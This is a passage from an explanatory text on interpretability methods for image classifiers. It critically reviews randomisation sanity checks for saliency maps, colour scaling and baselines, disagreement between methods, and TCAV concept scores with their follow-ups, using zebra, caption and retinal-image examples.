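The rank correlation between the two maps is exactly 0 for signed values and 0.78 for absolute values. The 0.78 comes entirely from the black pixels. At the white pixels, the absolute values differ as much as they can, with a 2 in one map wherever the other has a 1. A viewer would still see the same bright stripes in both maps.

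*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already made this point about an earlier workshop version of the study. Nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns zero to every black pixel, so the rank correlation of absolute values is close to 1 for any two networks. The correlation fell to 0.0 when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, and levelled off at around 0.4 when they used absolute values but left out the black pixels. They got almost the same value, 0.42, by multiplying digits by two unrelated lists of random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the digit itself.

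Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that the numbers Integrated Gradients produces do depend on the network. It is less reassuring about the visualisations, and they acknowledge that people look at these rather than the numbers.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication. The Integrated Gradients maps of an Inception network then looked random from the third step of the randomisation, while the usual maps still showed the image. The SSIM also fell by almost half. They recommend that users compare their maps with and without the multiplication. This is good advice and takes little effort, but without the multiplication the attributions no longer add up to the change in score.

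*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) still multiplies the gradient by the input, but it compares the gradients of all the class scores instead of using only the chosen one, and sets irrelevant pixels to zero. Gradient times input then passes both tests. The result fits the earlier calculation for "zebra" and "horse", in which the head disappeared from the map once the comparison included the second class.

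### Edges without a classifier

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its resistance to randomisation needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using training data or classes. Some of the maps looked strikingly like this output, most of all those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

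A very small network shows how edges can get into a map. It slides a single filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up everything that comes out. Away from the border, the gradient of the total for the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

where $w$ holds the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 at the positions where the ReLU passes its input on and 0 elsewhere. On a plain patch of sky, the ReLUs around every pixel are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Where a black stripe meets a white one, some of the ReLUs are on and others off, and the gradient differs from that of the surroundings. The stripes therefore appear in the map even if the nine weights are random.

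Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same happens in deep networks. If it does, the network's architecture alone can produce a plausible map of a zebra. A zebra has more edges than most animals, and nearly all of them lie where an ecologist would expect the evidence to be. The researchers call this danger confirmation bias. An edge detector also highlights the features that seem relevant to the class, and the viewer infers that the network used them.

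### Signs, scales and clipping

Someone has to choose how to turn the attributions into colours, and that choice determines which changes are visible. Adebayo and colleagues displayed their maps in two ways. One used absolute values, which hides whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The other used different colours for positive and negative values. In the eight-pixel example, the first display shows the same stripes for both networks, with small differences in brightness. The second shows two red stripes followed by two blue ones for the trained network, and alternating colours for the randomised one.

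Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative values in different colours for this reason. In their maps of a handwritten 8, parts of the digit flip from positive to negative as the network becomes random. They add that the trained network's map highlights whole strokes, while the later maps look disjointed. But a viewer rarely has maps from both the trained and the randomised network. Someone who saw only the alternating colours would still see a striped zebra, and could not know that the colours should be in a different order.

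Scaling the colours also hides the size of the attributions. Most software gives the lowest value in each map the darkest colour and the highest the brightest, so the picture would stay the same if every attribution shrank to a thousandth of its size. Sundararajan and Taly printed the sum of the attributions under each map. As they randomised the network, the sums approached zero because the score for the digit had collapsed, but this was not visible in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps in a similar way and argue that losing the total would not have affected how people perceive them. That may be true of the picture, but printing the total beside it would have shown viewers that the attributions had shrunk.

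Clipping is a compromise between these problems. Smilkov and colleagues capped their maps at the 99th percentile, which made faint regions visible. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, this cap also gives the top 500 or so pixels the same brightness, even if one has a hundred times the attribution of another. Readers cannot tell from a finished heatmap which of these choices its maker made, though none of them is wrong.

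### Whether the test suits the photographs

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that Adebayo and colleagues chose tasks on which even a perfect method might seem to fail. A correct map for a network trained on handwritten digits highlights the digit, but a correct map for a random network may also highlight it, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps then agree because of the task, and their agreement does not show whether the method works. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same effect.

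They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should respond to something that a random one would not single out. For one task, they deleted half of the digit from about half the images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. For another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. The last task paired a photograph from a group of classes that included espresso and banana with one from a group that included baboon and payphone. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label.

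On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. For a pair of photographs showing an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map had positive values only on the espresso, while the random network's map had them on both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

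This result is probably compatible with that of Selvaraju and colleagues, who got nearly the same guided backpropagation map for "tiger cat" and "boxer", although the two seem to conflict. The network with the espresso had learned to ignore baboons whatever its output, but a network that classifies both cats and dogs needs to detect both animals, each for a different class.

So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, if the task forces the network to disregard part of the picture. This corrects the claim that the method is independent of the network. It does not help the ecologist much, because most of her photographs show one animal, and the maps of a trained and an untrained network look alike for such pictures.

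### How much a map ought to change

The test also assumes that a good map changes a great deal when the weights do. Binder, Weber and colleagues dispute this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They had noticed that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in the randomisation test but well when researchers cover the highlighted regions. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-valued regions with blurred copies. The predicted probability fell further for regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP than for those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Binder and four co-authors helped to invent LRP, so they were not neutral, but readers can check their mathematical explanation.

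Part of the explanation is that noise does well in the test. SSIM multiplies two factors, one of which is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is tiny. A program that produced new random noise each time, without using the network, would therefore get an almost perfect result. Similarly, in the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, two maps of pure noise had an SSIM below 0.001. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

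The rest of the explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map has to leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit in the next layer gets random weights, and one group of its inputs has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the strong group's contribution to the unit is positive, the weak group's contribution will match or exceed it in at most about 3% of cases, by the formula of Binder and colleagues.

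Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained closely correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed either.

These arguments justify some of the similarity that counted against LRP and guided backpropagation. They are less convincing for the hand X-ray, where no trained layer was left and the map still looked the same. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the test as a check of whether the weights affect the map at all, and reject it only as a way to rank methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents them as a condition that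 even the most naive method should meet.

### Reruns on newer methods and vision transformers

Researchers still use the test for new methods, often with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers picked at random instead of starting at the top. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for the SplitLRP method. Some similarity is expected when so much of the network is intact, but a correlation this high means that the learned weights in those three layers had almost no influence on the order of the pixels.

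Most of the original evidence comes from convolutional networks, and the results for vision transformers are patchy. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomisation destroys its own method's maps, but relies on visual examples. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a transformer designed to produce maps of its patches. After randomisation, these maps had a low rank correlation with the originals but a higher ordinary correlation, so the result depends on the measure used.

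The clearest case is in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces a medical-image transformer with a built-in map. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means that two maps are proportional. But the rank correlation between the two maps' patches was negative, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was only 0.109, compared with 0.10 expected by chance.

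Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, if two patches have attributions of 0.5 and 0.6 in one map and 0.6 and 0.5 in the other, the cosine similarity is 0.98 even though the order is reversed. RISE had a cosine similarity close to 1 in the same test, and *qZACH-ViT* advises caution about RISE's good results elsewhere. Integrated Gradients changed most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. It did better here than with the junco, but cosine similarity takes account of signs, which a person looking at the map might overlook.

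### The same network with a different map

A map can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits in which black was 0 and white was 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the network to compensate. A unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$. If every input changes by $m$, replacing the constant $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ gives exactly the same result:

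$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b.$$

The two networks had the same weights and made the same prediction for every digit. Their gradients were identical, as were their maps from guided backpropagation and PatternNet. Gradient times input produced different maps. It can mark only the white strokes for the first network, where the black background has the value 0, and only the background for the second, where the strokes have the value 0. A viewer would think that one network uses the digit and the other uses the space around it.

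The Integrated Gradients maps agreed if the baseline was the darkest colour in the data, which moved with the shift, and differed if the baseline was always zero. Kindermans and colleagues therefore regard the choice of baseline as part of the explanation, and they note that users may misrepresent a network without intending to. People can also alter maps deliberately without changing the classifier's predictions.

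### Choosing between maps that disagree

A developer often has maps from several methods for one photograph. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said that they almost always use more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they mostly meant that the most important features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all of them thought that the scores that different methods give to features can't be compared.

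For images, disagreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or single pixels. The researchers applied six methods to 1,449 photographs. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. The segments came from outlines supplied with the photographs, so there were far fewer segments than pixels to rank, which alone would make agreement easier.

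Two maps can disagree and both be correct. For the two-pixel classifier, the gradient and Integrated Gradients gave different results, both correct, because they measure different things. A developer who knows which of these matters can choose the method that measures it.

The participants in a second study by Krishna and colleagues seldom chose in this way. Thirteen people from universities and 12 from companies compared pairs of explanations for a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In about a third of their answers, they preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent, without reference to the explanations shown. In another third, they picked the explanation that better matched their intuition. The data had seven features, such as age and number of previous offences, so these results may not carry over to images.

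Fourteen participants said they had also seen such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no way of deciding. Only two mentioned measuring how faithful the explanations were.

Choosing by intuition is a particular problem for image maps because it favours whichever method highlights the object, and guided backpropagation did that for the hand X-ray with no trained weights. A developer who tried several methods on a zebra image and kept the most convincing map would be selecting for plausibility, and the more methods she tried, the more likely she would be to find a map that matched her expectations.

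## The cab with a printed caption: saliency maps and concept scores put to the same question

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Been Kim and colleagues criticize saliency maps for two reasons. Each map explains only one photograph, so a person has to assess many maps by hand to reach a conclusion about a whole class. The person also has no control over which property a map highlights. In their example, the map for one cat photograph marks the ears more brightly than the map for another. A person can't tell from these two maps how much ears matter to the class "cat".

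TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is an alternative to saliency maps in which a person first names the property to test. To compare the two methods, its developers trained networks on photographs with printed captions and checked whether each method revealed if a network relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV was mostly right, while people who read the saliency maps did about as well as chance.

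### From example images to a direction

Suppose the ecologist wants to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects photographs of striped things, such as shirts and awnings, and a second set of random photographs. None need to come from the classifier's training data. In one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, which they found with an image search engine.

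She also chooses a layer of the network. A program runs both sets of photographs through the network up to that layer and records the activations. If the layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions, each photograph becomes a list of about 100,000 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The program then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped examples from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

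If the boundary separates the two sets well, the layer contains information about stripes. As Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *$\alpha$-TCAV*, point out, whether the network uses this information for its prediction is a separate question. TCAV addresses it with a derivative. A gradient map shows how the class score would respond to a small change in one pixel, and TCAV calculates how it would respond if the layer's activations moved slightly along the CAV:

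$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon\, v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l.$$

Here $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ is the CAV for concept $C$. A positive result means that making the activations a little more like those of striped things would raise the "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive result:

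$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images with the label $k$.

### Five zebras and one score

This simplified example uses a layer with two units and five photographs of zebras. The CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. For each photograph, the program multiplies the gradient by the CAV, unit by unit, and adds the two products.

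| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Calculation | Derivative along the CAV | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 | −0.2 | no |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 + 0 | 0.3 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| 5 | (0, −0.1) | 0 − 0.08 | −0.08 | no |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. Photographs 1 and 4 count equally, although the "zebra" score is ten times as sensitive to stripes in photograph 1 as in photograph 4. The average derivative is 0.44, but without photograph 1 it would be 0.055.

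Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends only on the signs of the derivatives and that another measure could account for their size. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explain that the score uses signs because nobody knows in advance what counts as a large derivative. A share between 0 and 1 avoids this problem and is easy to read, but it can't show how much a concept contributes.

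According to Schnoor and colleagues, TCAV scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 indicate that a concept's influence is mostly positive, neutral or mostly negative. But the score would also be 0.5 if stripes strongly raised the network's output for "zebra" on half of the zebra images and strongly lowered it on the other half. And if the network ignored stripes completely, every derivative would be zero, so none would count as positive and the TCAV score would be 0, the same as if stripes always lowered the output.

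Because TCAV relies on the gradient, it also has the problem of saturation. If a zebra's stripes have already had their full effect on the prediction, the derivative along the CAV could be zero. Schrouff and colleagues add that a high derivative could precede a rise in the predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

The signs of the derivatives depend on the direction of the CAV. Different example pictures might have given a CAV of (0.8, 0.6), about 16 degrees from the original. The derivative would then be 0.2 for photograph 2 and −0.2 for photograph 4. Because these two gradients point in opposite directions, the changes cancel and the score remains 0.6. If photograph 4 had had the same gradient as photograph 2, the score would have been 0.4 with the original CAV and 0.8 with the new one. Photograph 5 is negative in both cases, although its derivative is closest to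 zero. A sign changes most easily when the photograph's gradient is nearly at right angles to the CAV.

A more precisely estimated CAV does not necessarily solve this. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), Schnoor and colleagues measured how much TCAV scores for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" varied between repetitions. In many settings, the variation fell as they used more random pictures, but then levelled off. They suggest that some photographs lie so close to the border between positive and negative that even tiny changes flip them. They therefore replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that counts values near zero as about 0.5. In the simplest setting of their formula, photograph 1 would count for 0.98 and photograph 4 for 0.58.

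### Repeated runs against random pictures

A program can compute a CAV for any set of pictures, including a random set that represents no concept. To filter out meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures for comparison each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the TCAV scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. They also make the test stricter because they are testing two hypotheses.

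In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but its scores were too inconsistent to pass the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the published software compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5, as the paper does. If random CAVs averaged 0.7 for some class, a concept that also scored 0.7 could pass the paper's test and fail the software's. Someone who reports that a concept was "significant" therefore needs to state which test they used.

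Passing either test is weaker evidence than it may seem. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the label, and the network classified every test image correctly. Colour still had a significant TCAV score in two of the network's three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but the score does not depend on their size. Colour scored close to zero in a variant that combines CAVs with Integrated Gradients and takes size into account.

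The zebra result partly supports the ecologist, because stripes scored higher than dots and zigzags. But the engineer had suspected the outline, which was not among the concepts compared. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that a TCAV score shows whether a concept is related to the prediction, but not whether the tested concepts together account for it. Settling the argument would require pictures of zebra-shaped things without stripes.

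### Cabs, cucumbers and captions

To test whether TCAV gives correct answers, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose behaviour they already understood. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and printed a word at the bottom of each. In one version, the word always matched the photograph, so every cab had the caption "cab". In other versions, they replaced some captions with random words such as "rabbit". At a noise level of 30%, for example, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced.

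The researchers trained four networks, each with a different noise level between 0% and 100%. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the picture, the caption or both. To estimate which it had learned to use, they tested it on photographs without captions. If it still classified them well, they concluded that it relied mainly on the picture, and if its accuracy dropped, that it relied on the caption. They call the result an approximate ground truth.

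For TCAV, they made two kinds of CAV for each class. They made the picture CAV from photographs of the class, and the caption CAV from images in which the printed word was intact but all the other pixels were randomly shuffled.

All four networks still recognised cabs without captions, which indicated that they relied more on the picture at every noise level. The TCAV score for the picture was also high for cabs. Cucumbers were a better test because the networks differed. As the captions became noisier, accuracy on cucumbers without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV closely tracks the ground truth.

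### Fifty people with saliency maps

The researchers then asked whether people could get the same answer from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

Each worker saw maps for only one network and completed six tasks in random order, one for each combination of class and map type. Each task showed four photographs with their maps. The worker rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and their own confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The study used 60 photographs and 120 maps.

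The workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They made about 300 judgements, six each, so this result is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 58% if we treat the judgements as independent. In more than half the conditions, they either rated the wrong one as significantly more important or saw no significant difference. For cabs, they thought the network trained with correct captions relied more on the caption, and they saw no clear difference for the network trained with random captions. Whenever one type of map led them to the right answer, the other type did not.

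The workers were very confident about a similar share of their right and wrong answers, so a developer in their position could not have relied on confidence to tell which conclusions were wrong.

This is a poor result for a task that should suit saliency maps. A caption occupies its own strip of the photograph, so nobody has to distinguish properties that share the same pixels, like the stripes and outline of a zebra. The source tag on the horse photographs was also printed text in a separate place, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used the map to find a real fault. But they only had to notice that a highlight was in the wrong place, while the workers had to compare two highlighted areas and decide which mattered more.

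The caption and the picture are hard to compare because they differ in size. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, with 100 in the caption and 900 in the picture. If the average attribution is 0.5 in the caption and 0.1 in the picture, the caption looks much brighter, but its attributions add up to 50 and the picture's add up to 90. A worker who judges by brightness will choose the caption, while one who somehow estimates the total will choose the picture. The workers were asked about "importance", which could mean either brightness or the total.

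### Two differences in one comparison

The experiment compares TCAV with saliency maps, but the two conditions differed in more than the method. The researchers gave TCAV the two possible answers in advance, as a CAV for the picture and a CAV for the caption, and a program counted the positive derivatives over a class. The workers judged four maps by eye. If TCAV did better, it could be because concepts are more informative than pixels, or because counting over many images is more reliable than looking at a few.

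Two further conditions would have helped separate these explanations. In one, people would have seen the TCAV scores. Yeh and colleagues, describing the experiment, write that users given TCAV scores were "almost always" right, but the original paper reports no such group. Such a group would not have proved much anyway, because with a high bar for "picture" and a low one for "caption", people would only have had to see which bar was taller.

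In the other missing condition, a program would have read the maps. The researchers knew where the caption was, so the program could have summed or averaged the attributions inside and outside it for every image in a class. This would have given saliency maps TCAV's two advantages: a named pair of alternatives and a number for the class.

The ground truth also has a weakness. When the captions are always correct, a network might learn to recognise a cab from either the picture or the word, like the two-pixel classifier for which one white pixel was enough. It would then do well without captions, and the researchers would conclude that it relied on the picture. But it might do equally well with the caption alone, which they do not report testing. A map that highlighted the caption would be accurate for such a network, but the researchers would have marked workers wrong for believing it.

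This objection does not apply to the network trained with random captions, because the words could not have helped it to recognise anything. The workers still saw no clear difference between picture and caption in its maps for cabs. So the finding that people misread these maps still holds, although the 52% figure may understate how well they did.

### Letting a program read the map

A year later, Kim helped to add a test in which a program evaluates the maps. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, note that the caption experiment had no quantitative measure for the saliency maps, only the workers' judgements. They made 100,000 new images by cutting objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasting them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten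 kinds of scene. Because they had pasted the objects in, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to them.

They trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object network therefore relied on the objects much more than the scene network did, and a good explanation should reflect this.

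For each image, the program averages the attributions over the object:

$$g(f,x) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, e_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in the saliency map of network $f$ for image $x$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $m_i$ is 1 if the pixel lies on the object and 0 if it does not. A second average, over all correctly classified images, gives a single number $G_c$ for the object's importance. The model contrast score is the difference between the two networks:

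$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_{\text{object}}) - G_c(f_{\text{scene}}).$$

For TCAV, $G_c$ is simply the TCAV score of the object.

TCAV had the highest contrast score, followed closely by Grad-CAM and then by SmoothGrad. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly differed between the networks. Yang and Kim say it is hard to rank the methods by looking at the maps, which is consistent with the difficulties the workers had.

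They repeated the comparison in finer steps by training scene networks on data in which a dog appeared in one to ten of the ten scene classes. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests is a good clue to that class, but it becomes less useful as it appears in more classes, and useless when it appears in all ten. The researchers measured the dog's real importance by removing it and recording the fall in accuracy. TCAV's contrast scores had the highest correlation with this fall, closely followed by Grad-CAM's. The other methods' scores changed much less.

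A pixel-level method can come close to TCAV when a program averages its maps over a named region. This suggests that the saliency maps failed in the caption experiment partly because people read them by eye. The choice of maps probably contributed too, because the workers saw maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which did worse than Grad-CAM here even when a program averaged them. The saliency condition might have matched TCAV with Grad-CAM maps and a program to average them, but nobody tried this on the captions.

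The contrast score also favours TCAV because it is an absolute difference, and saliency maps are mostly dark, so their averages tend to be small. If the average attribution of a dog halves from 0.2 in one network to 0.1 in another, the contrast is only 0.1, while a TCAV score that halves from 1 to 0.5 gives a contrast of 0.5. The correlation with the fall in accuracy is the more convincing result because it does not depend on scale.

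Schrouff and colleagues later used the same data and found a problem with TCAV. Objects and scenes that did not matter to a network should have had TCAV scores of about 0.5, but their scores were typically close to 0 or 1. A large contrast could therefore arise partly because an irrelevant object happened to score 0.

In another test, Yang and Kim computed a dog-shaped patch that barely changed the network's outputs when added to an image. For over 80% of images, most of the saliency methods gave the region much more importance once the patch was added. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient mostly avoided this. Integrated Gradients was affected, probably because it multiplies by the input. It might have given high attributions to a conspicuous caption in the same way.

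Averaging over a region addresses the first of Kim and colleagues' complaints, since nobody has to inspect the maps one by one, but it only partly addresses the second. A person can choose the region, but they need it outlined in every image, which is easy for pasted dogs and laborious for ordinary photographs. The average also describes only a location, so an average for the zebra's flank would not separate the stripes from the animal's shape.

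### Grading eye disease

TCAV is most attractive where experts already have names for the properties that should matter. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) from photographs of the back of the eye. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors choose a grade by looking for specific findings, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment.

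For grade 4, the TCAV scores agreed with medical practice. They were high for the findings doctors associate with this grade and low for one they don't. For grade 1, the scores partly disagreed. Another finding, abbreviated HMA, scored relatively high, although it normally indicates a higher grade. The network also often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

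A heatmap rarely makes this kind of conversation possible. It could show the doctor that a patch of the retina mattered, but here she learned which of her own diagnostic terms to question. However, the proposed link to the network's errors is weaker than it sounds. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that moving towards HMA would raise the grade 1 score, which would not by itself push a mild case into grade 2. To explain the errors, the researchers would also need to know how moving towards HMA changes the grade 2 score for the same photographs.

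Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the exercise with public data and a different network. For each of six findings, they used 45 photographs with the finding and 20 different sets of 45 photographs without it, balancing the other findings between the two groups. They then calculated TCAV scores for 50 photographs of each grade.

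Microaneurysms had the highest score for grade 1, which agrees with the diagnostic criteria, since they should be the only abnormality at that stage. For grade 2, intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) scored highest, though doctors associate them mainly with grade 3. This could be a fault in the network, whose accuracy, averaged equally over the grades, was only 62%. It may also come from the example photographs used to define the concept. They all came from the only data set with IRMA labels, and the choice of probe images affects every concept score. An eye specialist can recognise that the result is odd, but can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

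A doctor with a particular patient needs an explanation of that patient's photograph. The score for grade 2 describes 50 photographs, and the patient's may be one of those with a negative derivative. The score also gives no location, so the doctor can't use it to check whether the network found the abnormality in the right part of the retina.

### Locating a concept in one photograph

*Visual-TCAV* combines saliency maps with concept scores. For a single photograph and a named concept, it produces a map of where the network detects the concept and a number for how much the concept contributes to a class.

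The program first calculates a CAV by subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. It averages the result over all positions, which leaves one weight $p_i^c$ for each channel $i$. The concept map is then a weighted sum of the channels:

$$M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i^c\, F_i\Big),$$

where $F_i$ is the grid of activations of channel $i$ for the photograph. Grad-CAM uses the same formula with different weights. Its weights come from the gradient of a class score, so its map changes with the class. The weights here come from the example pictures, so the map for "striped" is the same whether the class in question is "zebra" or "horse".

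To connect the concept to a class, the program applies Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, with zero activations as the baseline. It keeps the positive attributions and scales them so that they sum to at most 1. It then adds them up, giving more weight to channels that respond to the concept and to positions where the concept map is bright:

$$a^{c,k} = \sum\Big(\hat M^c \odot \sum_i \hat p_i^c\, \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}{}_i^k\Big).$$

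The hats mark values that the program has scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Averaging $a^{c,k}$ over many photographs, such as 200 photographs of zebras, gives a number for the class.

In one example, a network labelled an ox as a Dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score, which explains the mistake well. An ordinary heatmap would have marked the ox's coat, and the viewer would have had to work out that the spots mattered.

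The method could also help the ecologist and the engineer. Their maps for "striped" and "outline" might both highlight the zebra's flank, but each concept would have its own number. A channel that responds to both properties contributes to both numbers, so they would not divide the score into separate shares. *Visual-TCAV* warns against adding the attributions of different concepts for this reason. The ecologist could still use the maps to check her example pictures. If the map for "striped" highlighted the grass, she would know that the pictures had not taught the program what she meant.

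The paper also includes a new version of the caption experiment. The classes are again zebra, taxi and cucumber, but the caption is now a tag with a letter ("Z" for zebra, "T" for taxi, "C" for cucumber) in a coloured square of random size and position. The researchers trained five networks on data in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images had the tag. To establish the ground truth, they gave each network photographs with the wrong tag, such as a taxi with a "Z". This is a better test than removing the caption, because the picture and the tag point to different classes and the prediction indicates which one the network relied on.

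TCAV did less well than in the original experiment. For the network trained without tags, its scores were correct. For the other networks, they were high for both the object and the tag, even where accuracy on the wrongly tagged photographs had collapsed. The likely reason is that TCAV counts a weak positive influence the same as a strong one, as the five zebras illustrate. The new attributions, which take account of the size of the influence, followed the accuracy much more closely.

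A later version of *Visual-TCAV* repeats the map-reading study with GPT-5, a language model that can process images, instead of human workers. The researchers showed it 60 photographs with explanations for two of the networks and asked whether the object or the tag contributed more to the network's decision. GPT-5 was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with Integrated Gradients.

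This comparison has the same flaw as the original. GPT-5 received a single heatmap for each of the other methods, but for Visual-TCAV it received a separate map for each of the two concepts, along with example pictures and the attributions as numbers. The researchers also counted "don't know" as wrong, and GPT-5 gave this answer for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps. It got 84% of the Grad-CAM questions it answered right. It is also unknown whether a language model misreads heatmaps the way people do.

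Neither kind of explanation revealed the rule learned by the network trained only on tagged images. That network called an image "zebra" if it contained neither a "T" nor a "C", whether or not it contained a "Z". The attribution of the "Z" was therefore close to zero, and Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients did not highlight it. These results were correct, but a saliency map cannot mark a missing "T", and a list of concepts includes "no T and no C" only if somebody thinks of testing it.

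## Predicting and checking a classifier with the help of maps

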